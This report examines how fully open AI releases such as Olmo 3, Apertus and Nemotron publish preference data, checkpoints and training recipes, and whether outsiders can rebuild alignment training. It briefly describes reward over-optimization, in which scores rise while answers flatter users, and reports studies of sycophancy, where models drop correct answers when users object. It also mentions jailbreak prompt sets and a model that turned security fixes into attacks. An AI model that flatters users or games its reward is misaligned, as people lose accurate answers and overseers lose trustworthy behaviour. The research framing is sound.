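# Can open alignment work be rebuilt? Preference data, reward models, training recipes and checkpoints in open AI releases

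## What an alignment release contains and what it means to rebuild one

A developer first trains a large language model on trillions of words to predict what comes next, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests. Researchers call this later stage post-training. It includes alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. Many developers let anyone download the finished model. Far fewer publish the example answers it was trained on, the judgements about which of two answers is better, the training code and the copies of the model saved during training. An outsider who has only the finished model can test what it does, but usually needs these other pieces to find out why it does that or whether the published method really produces it.

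*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of post-training by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, which means it had been pretrained but not post-trained, gave the name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that researchers made by post-training the same base model, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

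### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3 Instruct 7B is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published almost everything that went into this assistant. The "7B" means that it has seven billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage.

Pretraining produces the base model. The model trains first on about 5.9 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and code, then goes through two much shorter phases on selected material.

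The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. It produces an SFT checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights at that point in training. Ai2 used 2,152,112 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code, safety and tool use. Other models wrote many of the answers, and Ai2 replaced old ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The dataset alone does not show that Ai2 started this stage from the SFT checkpoint of a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, rather than from the base model. Olmo 3 Think had already trained on about 2.27 million examples of its own. In a trial on an intermediate version, starting from the sibling's checkpoint raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Anyone rebuilding the assistant therefore also needs the sibling's data or its checkpoint.

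The next component is preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers and a label marking which answer is better. People supplied the labels in the early work, but models and rules of thumb supplied them for Olmo 3 Instruct, whose dataset holds 259,922 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of this dataset. In about 125,000 pairs, the answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B is always labeled better than the one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, a method known as delta learning. In another 125,000 or so, GPT-4.1 provided AI feedback (labels that a model produces instead of a person) on answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

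A developer can use such pairs in two ways. The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a separate reward model on the pairs to give any answer a numerical score. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting checkpoint. RLHF produces two artifacts, the reward model and the new checkpoint. The reward model is of interest in its own right because it only approximates what people want. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* that if training optimizes the score too strongly, the score can keep rising while quality falls, and answers can grow long and match what users want to hear.

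The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2 used DPO to train the SFT checkpoint on the pairs, which produced a DPO checkpoint.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and assigns the reward. For Olmo 3 Instruct, this stage started from a DPO checkpoint and used 171,950 prompts. The programs compared mathematical results with reference answers, ran code against tests, or checked that replies obeyed the constraints in the prompt. About 50,000 of the prompts were general chat, where no program can mark a reply right or wrong, so another language model scored those replies between 0 and 1. Ai2 ran this stage from two different DPO checkpoints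 and chose the final model by benchmark scores, answer length and what the team calls a "vibe test", in which people try the model out by hand.

### The artifacts in a complete release

Put together, the stages give a list of what a complete release would hold.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, and the order in which the model saw it | Base model and intermediate checkpoints |
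| SFT | A starting checkpoint; prompts with example answers | SFT checkpoint |
| Preference collection | Prompts; candidate answers and their authors; the instructions to the people or models judging them | Labelled preference data |
| Reward modelling (RLHF only) | A starting checkpoint; preference data | Reward model |
| RLHF or DPO | SFT checkpoint; prompts and the reward model for RLHF, preference data for DPO | Preference-tuned checkpoint |
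| RLVR | Preference-tuned checkpoint; prompts; reference answers; checking programs and any judge model | Final assistant |

Rebuilding any row also requires the relevant part of the recipe, which includes the ordered training stages and their data mixtures, code, settings and software versions. Training logs and evaluation code help a rebuilder see where a new run diverges from the original. A record of how the developer chose among candidate checkpoints would also help, although informal "vibe tests" are hard to document.

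Small omissions from this list can stop a study. Blank and colleagues could not calculate how the behaviour of the models that wrote the Tülu 3 preference data relates to that of the assistant trained on it, because the dataset does not specify which model wrote each answer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared the assistant's brand preferences with those of the model that judged the pairs in the same data. The judge was an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, but the study queried the current GPT-4o, which only approximates it.

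Most public models come with only a small part of the list. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. Qwen3 32B is an example. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released even its base model, so nobody outside the company can compare the assistant with what it was before post-training. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Usage varies, and Lambert (2026) calls models with public weights, data and code "open source" in *Open Language Models*. He also treats openness as a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because the company releases much but not all of their data.

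Fully open releases came later than the training methods. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize text by RLHF, extending a first attempt from the year before. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT made SFT, then a reward model, then RLHF the standard recipe. Pythia, released by the research group EleutherAI in April 2023, gave outsiders a suite of models with open data and 154 checkpoints each, but it covered only pretraining. Ai2's first OLMo followed in February 2024; *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools for reproducing the order of the training data. An open post-training release came that November, when *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR and came with data, code, weights and a report for people who wanted to reproduce the work. Its premise was that post-training data and recipes were both what mattered most and what was least transparent.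 *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same recipe to a new base model. In November 2025, Olmo 3 covered the whole path from pretraining text to final assistant for a new generation of models, including ones that reason step by step. Newer releases have followed this pattern, including the one described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which has checkpoints from every major stage.

### Three standards for a rebuild

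Rebuilding an artifact means producing it again from its published inputs. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how close the copy has to be to the original, and people who argue about reproducibility often use different standards.

The strictest standard for a rebuild is identical weights, meaning that the new training run ends with exactly the same billions of numbers as the old one. Comparing the two files is enough to check this, so no judgement is needed. Identical weights are also the only result that ties a model firmly to its published inputs. If a copy only behaves like the original, the original may still have had an undisclosed input whose effect appears only on unusual prompts.

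A looser standard is similar behaviour within a stated tolerance. The rebuilder picks some tests, says in advance how large a difference counts as a failure, and compares scores. The tolerance has to allow for test noise, because even an unchanged model scores differently from one round of testing to the next. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models. The typical spread (one standard deviation) was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A rebuilt model that scores one point lower on GPQA may therefore be no worse than the original, while the same gap on MMLU needs an explanation. A fresh training run adds further variation, so a tolerance that allows only for test noise would fail some rebuilds that were done correctly.

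Ai2 has in effect applied the behavioural standard to its own work. It first ran the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Think 7B on an early version of its training software, which took about 15 days. It later repeated the run on rewritten software in 6 days, with what the team calls "similar performance". This is encouraging, but "similar" does not specify a tolerance, and the people who repeated the run had also built the original.

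Under the third standard, the copy may differ from the original in its weights and in many individual answers, as long as studying either one would lead to the same research conclusion.

A rebuilt model can support the same research conclusion as the original without matching its weights or its answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five of the smaller Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each. They kept the code, settings and source data but changed the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the starting weights and the way the software shuffled and packed the text. The new runs started from different weights, so they could not end with identical ones, and they also gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between a new run and the original seed was about 0.5, on a scale where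 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. The models began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and the later phases of learning also happened at matching points in training. A researcher asking when such models acquire their abilities would have reached the same conclusion from nearly any of the runs.

These copies meet the behavioural standard if the test is average accuracy with a reasonable tolerance, but not if it compares answers one by one. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training error. Someone who did a single run with one of those seeds might have wrongly concluded that the original result was a fluke. These results come from pretraining small models, so they do not settle how stable alignment training is.

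### Why safety researchers want to rebuild alignment work

One reason to rebuild a release is to check the developer's claims. The lowest class in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, requires the model's architecture, final weights and light documentation. According to the framework, people can use and modify such a model, but the release doesn't contain enough to reproduce it or confirm all of the producer's claims. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an example of the errors that can go unnoticed. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. The gains did not hold up, because the papers listed much lower scores for the models before that training than earlier reports had. Checking a claimed improvement therefore requires the model from before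 training as well as the trained one. It can also require the training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if test questions have leaked into undisclosed data, even meaningless rewards can seem to work as well as real ones. The same applies to claims that a stage of training made a model safer.

A second reason is to find which stage caused a behaviour. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons the answer when the user objects. They put 1,000 questions to the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, with 11 different objections. The SFT checkpoint abandoned its answer 12.5% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 31.6% and the final assistant 33.0%. Testing only the final assistant would not have shown that most of the increase came with DPO. Some behaviours develop more gradually. When *How Language Models Learn Taste* had the same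 family's 7B models choose a sauce, pesto rose from 5% of choices in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, so both stages contributed.

Saved checkpoints can show when a change appeared, but finding its cause requires new training runs. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on separate portions of its data. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than the official checkpoint showed, whereas training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21.1%. Neither run exactly reproduced Ai2's, but an exact copy was not needed to test whether the increase depended on which data was used.

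The third reason is to test a fix by changing one ingredient and running the stage again. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspect pairs, which they picked out with a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy did not fall. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as the better ones, cut the sycophancy rate to 0.6%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the MMLU exam to 39.3%, from 57.7% with the original labels, partly because many replies ran too long to reach an answer. The study's more promising suggestion is to draw the better and worse answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. An outsider can try any of these remedies on Olmo 3 because the SFT checkpoint, the preference pairs and the training settings are all public. Blank and colleagues had to confine their analysis to the OLMo and Tülu families because so few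 developers release post-training checkpoints and data.

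## What developers publish and what they withhold

The table compares Olmo 3 with six other releases, item by item. "Part" means the developer publishes some of the item, and "none listed" means the item is missing from published accounts of the release. "None trained" means the method did not need a separate reward model.

| Release | Base weights | Final weights | SFT data | Preference data | Reward model | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints |
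|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Unclear | Yes | No | No | None listed | Part | None listed |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA, from December 2025) | Yes, for Nano and Super | Yes | Part | Part | Yes, with Nano | Yes | None listed |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None trained | Yes | Yes |
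| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None trained | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss universities, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |

All seven developers in the table publish final weights, and most also publish base weights. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and OpenAI publish no post-training data, so outsiders cannot repeat any stage of their alignment training. The other four publish at least some SFT data and some preference data.

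The reward model column has the most empty cells, but an empty cell there doesn't always mean the developer withheld a model. DeepSeek used reward models late in R1's training and did not release them, while Ai2 and Hugging Face had none to publish.

The most complete releases are also the smallest models. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion and SmolLM3 has 3 billion. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, as 2.8 trillion. Anything researchers learn by retraining Apertus, Olmo 3 or SmolLM3 therefore comes from models at least 40 times smaller than Kimi K3.

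Moonshot AI released much of Kimi K3, but not enough for others to rebuild its alignment. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, offers the full weights. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company also published a technical report, fast low-level code for the model's attention layers, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale. These help people run the model or train a different one. For the training data, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a card the chipmaker wrote for its own model catalogue, lists both collection and labelling as "Undisclosed".

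K3's training method widens that gap. *Kimi K3*, an outside inventory of the release, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning of nine specialist models, each trained for one combination of subject area and reasoning effort. The final model then learned from all nine. Anyone rebuilding it would first have to produce nine specialists without the data used to train the originals.

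Outsiders don't even have the base model for gpt-oss, the version from before post-training. When gpt-oss came out, Ai2's Hannaneh Hajishirzi contrasted it in GeekWire's *Open-weight debate* with models such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can inspect. DeepSeek released more with R1, the oldest release in the table. It published the base model and R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. Researchers can compare the three models, but they cannot repeat the training that turned the base model into the other two.

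### What the fuller releases contain

Olmo 3 comes closest to releasing the complete list. For each phase of base training, Ettinger and colleagues released the exact text mixture the model saw and the larger pool they drew it from. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens. An outsider can repeat the run with the same mixture or test a different selection from the pool. The post-training data comes as separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning sets for the Think and Instruct models. Ai2 also published the programs that removed duplicates and test questions, the evaluation code and the training logs.

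The remaining gaps mostly concern how Ai2 made its choices. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. Informal testing influenced that choice, and the team judged its data filters partly with an internal benchmark handwritten by staff. An outsider can reuse the resulting settings but cannot fully repeat the selection process. Regenerating the data is harder still. Ai2 used two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, to generate many of the example answers, but it filtered the code answers using test cases generated by OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1.

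Apertus, a project of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, fills some gaps that hampered earlier studies. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) document version 1.5 in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They released the preference pairs and the whole pool of scored answers used to build them, so researchers can build different pairs from the same material. Their report also covers the judge model's instructions and the models that wrote the answers, information that the Tülu 3 preference data lacks for individual answers.

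The 8-billion-parameter Apertus comes as five models: base, SFT, RL, DPO and final. Unlike in Olmo 3, reinforcement learning with checkable answers came before DPO. The final step was an extra alignment stage based on the Apertus charter, a public document of principles for the models' behaviour. The 70-billion-parameter version skipped that stage, so rebuilding it requires a different recipe.

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company publishes its Nemotron models along with their data, training and evaluation recipes, and reinforcement learning environments. However, the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) limits the promised data to "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". If a model retrained on the public portion behaves differently from NVIDIA's, the cause could be the missing data or a mistake in the rebuild, and the release provides no way to tell which.

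Even so, outsiders get more from Nemotron than from any other release of similar size. NVIDIA has published a base version of Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family at 550 billion parameters, followed in June 2026. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters, and NVIDIA gives May 2026 as the cutoff for its post-training data.

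### How openness is defined and scored

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls a release of weights alone "open distribution". Several organisations have tried to define openness more formally. Some of their schemes accept a description of the data, while others give credit for releasing the data itself.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the complete training code. The developer must also describe its training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes how it obtained, selected and labelled the data, and where others can get the portions that are public or for sale. It does not have to release data that it cannot legally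 share.

Of the definition's requirements, the one on labelling bears most directly on alignment. If a developer paid people to compare answers and cannot publish the results, the definition lets it describe the labelling procedure instead. Someone who follows that procedure with new people will get new labels, which may differ from the originals on the contested cases that shape a model's behaviour. The definition is pass or fail. In the initiative's early trials, Pythia and OLMo passed, while the open-weight models Llama 2 and Mixtral failed.

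*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also rewards description, scoring companies out of 100 on what they disclose, whether or not their models are open. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new questions about how companies acquire data and from newly rated companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so it is weak evidence that any given company became more secretive. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

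Publishing weights does little to raise a company's transparency score. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta, which is known for its open-weight Llama models, fell from 60 to 31. A high score also doesn't guarantee that others can rebuild a company's work, since the company can earn points by explaining what it did without releasing the files.

The Model Openness Framework places a release in one of three classes based on its files. The top class, "Open Science", covers training data as well as code and weights. Stanford HAI has adopted that class as its own standard for open-source AI, but according to its summary, "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" can take the place of the data. The class shows which components are available and on what terms, but not whether running them produces the published model.

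Of the four schemes, the European Open Source AI Index separates post-training most clearly. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands grade each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 criteria. They grade the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the "end-user model", meaning the assistant after post-training, so publishing the pretraining corpus does not improve the grades for a closed alignment stage. However, one criterion covers all the end-user data, so SFT examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks share a grade. Reward models and intermediate checkpoints have no criteria of their own.

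The 2024 survey that grew into the index ranked BLOOMZ and OLMo as the most open of more than 40 text generators. BLOOMZ is an older model, trained on example answers without a preference stage. Its developers had no preference data to withhold, so its high rank is not evidence of whether anyone can rebuild RLHF.

None of these schemes requires anyone to run the training again. Google engineers repeated Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and the shorter phase after it on different software and chips, and matched the original on data held back from training (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). They stopped before post-training, and the author list includes the Ai2 team, so the reproduction was not fully independent. Still, it is stronger evidence of reproducibility than a high grade on any checklist.

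### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act gives open models lighter duties and requires very little in return that would help someone rebuild their alignment work. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the model is free and open-source. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights must be public, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model.

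A developer can meet those conditions without publishing any SFT data, preference data, reward model, training code or checkpoints. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The European Commission's template for the summary covers alignment as well as pretraining, and it has a section on data generated by other models. An outsider may learn from that section which model supplied the AI feedback, but won't get the labels. Xu and colleagues included documents based on the EU template in the first Apertus release, but people can retrain Apertus because its data is public too.

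Open-weight models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption, and the Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations and the larger Apertus 1.5 about 7 × 10²⁴, so both are below the threshold. A fully open model that used much more training compute than Apertus 1.5 would exceed it. The extra duties would mostly concern risk assessment and reporting to regulators, and again would not make training data public.

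The licence can also rule a model out. Commission guidelines from July 2025 do not count a licence as open-source if it restricts use by scale or requires a separate commercial agreement. Lambert lists Kimi K3 among the models whose licences require such an agreement above a revenue threshold. For Kimi K3, the threshold is $20 million and applies to companies that sell access to the model. This requirement alone probably disqualifies Kimi K3. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

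### Why developers hold material back

Cost is the reason open developers give most readily. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 Think 32B at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about nine of those days. The $2.75 million excludes the exploratory research that came before, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates can take up 82% of a training effort.

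These figures help to explain why few organisations train large models in the open, but not why a company that has already paid for the training withholds the data and checkpoints, since publishing files costs far less than making them. Ai2 argues that publishing experiments saves other labs from repeating them. This is a good reason for a charity or a government to pay for open work, but a poor one for a company, because the savings go to someone else.

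Labs compete over preference data and reinforcement learning tasks because good ones are scarce and easy to copy once they are public. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that newer labs buy closed datasets from brokers and build private training software, sometimes releasing a weaker version of the software. A lab that published the data it had bought would give its rivals the benefit for free. Landay replies that the main advances in AI design, including the transformer, came from published research that others could build on. He may well be right about the field as a whole, but a single company can still gain by reading everyone else's work and hiding its own.

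NVIDIA's behaviour suggests that the pressure depends on what a company sells. It mainly sells chips, and demand for chips grows as more people train models. Lambert lists this kind of motive among the reasons companies support open models: a company benefits when the things that go with its product are cheap and plentiful. The transparency scores fit the same explanation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about how they build their models. With only 13 companies, the comparison is suggestive at best, but it does show that commercial developers can disclose much more than most do.

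The legal reason for withholding data is partly that developers lack permission to share it. NVIDIA may use some data that it has no right to pass on. Publishing training text also makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work there, and human preference data raises contract and privacy problems. Fully open projects try to settle these issues before training. Ai2 filtered out examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. Xu and colleagues used only openly available data, left out material with restrictive licences and honoured website owners' opt-outs retroactively. This approach works for new models but not existing ones, and it narrows the choice of data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail open-weight ones in capability, but differences in budget could explain the gap as easily as differences in data.

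Misuse is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold other parts of a release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anyone who can download such a model can try this without seeing its training data. Once the weights are public, withholding the preference pairs prevents little of this kind of harm, but it does stop outsiders from checking how the developer trained the model to refuse requests.

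The exceptions include data that teaches a dangerous skill, which could help someone build that skill into another model, and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, which could help an attacker. Ai2 decided that the risk of helping attackers was acceptable for its sets. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think 7B includes 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection about attempts to get around a model's refusals, and 38,315 from a related safety set. A developer with more dangerous material could release those portions only to vetted researchers and publish the rest.

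### Who still builds fully open models

Xu and colleagues describe fully open models as "increasingly rare", and few teams train them from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Apertus, Marin and LLM360's K2-V2. Adding the teams behind Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Instella models brings the total to about half a dozen.

Marin, an open project supported by the non-profit Open Athena, is the most ambitious of the newcomers. Until 2026 it concentrated on pretraining. In October it released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that uses about 2 billion of them for each token. Feuer places it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He says that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord, and that a full technical report is planned for November. The report will help rebuilders considerably, because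 the exact settings of a training run are hard to find in a chat archive. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a much larger Marin run, with 535 billion parameters, more than seven times the size of the largest Apertus.

The future of Olmo matters more than that of any other series because so much outside research on post-training depends on it. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in early 2026 to work on large-scale AI, and Hilf said at the time that work on Olmo would continue. In May, the series' research lead, Iz Beltagy, said the team's plans included "scaled pretraining" and reinforcement learning, but reports in June suggested that the series might end.

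Ai2's later statements suggest the opposite. In July, Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) restated the institute's commitment to releasing data, code and checkpoints. The clearest sign came on 1 October, when Wiggers's *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026) called Ai2's new training software "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo". On 30 November, Ai2 wrote that its commitment to broadly accessible research "remains unchanged" and released Olmicro, a set of small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The announcement gave no date for a larger Olmo.

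It is unclear whether the next Olmo's post-training will be documented as thoroughly as the last one's. Lambert, who helped lead that work, left Ai2 in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that he never got another large post-training project going there after Olmo 3. He also thinks that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind those of the leading labs as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

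## Preference data: how it is made and which parts are missing

A public preference dataset is usually a table in which each row contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. To make one, the developer picks prompts, samples answers from one or more models, writes instructions for the judges, collects their judgements, filters the results and reduces what remains to pairs. The finished table often contains little besides these pairs and their prompts.

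### From prompts to pairs

HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, is a good dataset to follow through these steps because the company documented more than most developers do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected the dataset's 40,476 comparisons from human annotators.

The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. NVIDIA sampled them by language, topic and complexity. The dataset is unusually well documented, but because NVIDIA removed anything potentially unsafe, a model can learn little from it about refusing harmful requests.

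Public datasets normally keep their prompts, and many name the sources. They rarely include the prompts that the developer tried and dropped, although the choice of prompts can have surprising effects. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts in Olmo 3's preference data, scores on coding tests fell. They eventually drew up nine candidate mixtures by "expert intuition" and kept the one that tested best. An outsider can reuse that mixture, but anyone who wants a good one for a different model has to repeat the search.

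NVIDIA used 17 models to generate the answers, with two different models responding to each prompt. Any public dataset includes the text of the answers, but it may omit the names of the models that wrote them, as the Tülu 3 data shows. Without those names, nobody can generate more answers of the same kind.

The instructions to annotators are the part that outsiders see least. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that they normally stay inside the lab. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and now hosts it. NVIDIA printed its guidelines as an appendix. It told annotators, among other things, to mark down replies in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. If an assistant trained on NVIDIA's data comments its code heavily, readers can see that NVIDIA asked for comments. For most assistants, outsiders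 cannot tell whether a habit comes from the developer's instructions or the annotators' own taste.

Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 comparison. They chose among six options, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, or said that neither was valid, and they gave a short reason. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied those for general, science and coding tasks, and the translation company Translated supplied those for languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators usually said that one answer was clearly better, while Translated's tended to report slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. This pattern would not be visible in a table of chosen and rejected answers that omits the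 vendor and the strength of each preference.

Filtering also removes comparisons that would have been valuable to anyone studying how people disagree about good answers. NVIDIA dropped a comparison if even one annotator called both answers invalid. Otherwise it kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still lay more than two points apart. The remaining judgements agree very well, at about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because of the filtering.

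Finally, NVIDIA averaged the three judgements and rounded the result. It published the ties but left them out when training reward models. Other developers reduce their data further. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

### Why human judgements rarely become public

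Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says "very few" do. In both, he names the HelpSteer series as the closest example. HelpSteer2-Preference, from October 2024, has 9,125 comparisons, all in English and none about code. HelpSteer3-Preference is more than four times as large and covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Both datasets allow commercial use.

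Lambert does not explain why HelpSteer does not meet his standard. One likely reason is that most of its answers came from other companies' models. The dataset shows how NVIDIA collected one set of human judgements, but it is not a full record of the judgements behind any particular Nemotron assistant.

Lambert's explanation for the general shortage starts with how labs buy this data. Most pay a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators, and the vendor's default contract often forbids the buyer from publishing the data. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The lab uses the first batches for calibration and throws much of them away. By week four or five, it hopes to see the model improve. A smaller contract of this kind costs about $500,000, nearly a fifth of what Ai2 spent training Olmo 3 Think 32B. He thinks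 labs probably spend millions on data that never reaches a final model.

The weekly batches are hard to reproduce even where the contract allows publication. A lab can train on one batch and use the improved model to write the answers for the next, so each batch depends on the ones before it. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. To repeat such a process, an outsider would need every intermediate checkpoint and annotators who reacted to its answers as the original annotators did. If the developer merges the batches into one file, their order is also lost.

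The contract terms can be negotiated. NVIDIA bought judgements from Scale AI and Translated and published them, and it separately agreed with Mistral to release answers from two of Mistral's models. But NVIDIA is an attractive customer, and a university group would probably find it harder to get the same terms. Lambert describes vendors as short of capacity and inclined to favour big budgets and famous names. Many new teams avoid the problem by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

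### Why published pairs may not suit another model

Even a complete dataset may work less well on a model it wasn't made for. Researchers call preference data "on-policy" when the answers come from the model being trained or, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), from a recent checkpoint of that model. Lambert uses the term a little more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. Data from unrelated models is "off-policy".

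Off-policy data is less useful because learning to favour one answer in a pair may have little effect on what the model writes if it would never have written either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model's text can drift during training until it looks nothing like the pairs.

The mathematics of DPO makes the problem more precise. DPO gives every answer an implicit reward:

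reward = β × log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model)

Here β is a constant that controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Training raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and a pair has less effect as the gap between its rewards widens. An answer's reward depends only on the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model would write the chosen answer one time in a trillion. Raising that to one in a billion multiplies the probability by a thousand, so the pair then has less effect on training, even though the model will still almost never write the answer.

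*P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, extends this reasoning and concludes that DPO cannot teach an answer that the starting model would never produce. Strictly, this is true only of answers with a probability of zero, and language models give every answer some small probability. In practice, a model can still learn from off-policy pairs, but it learns inefficiently from some of them.

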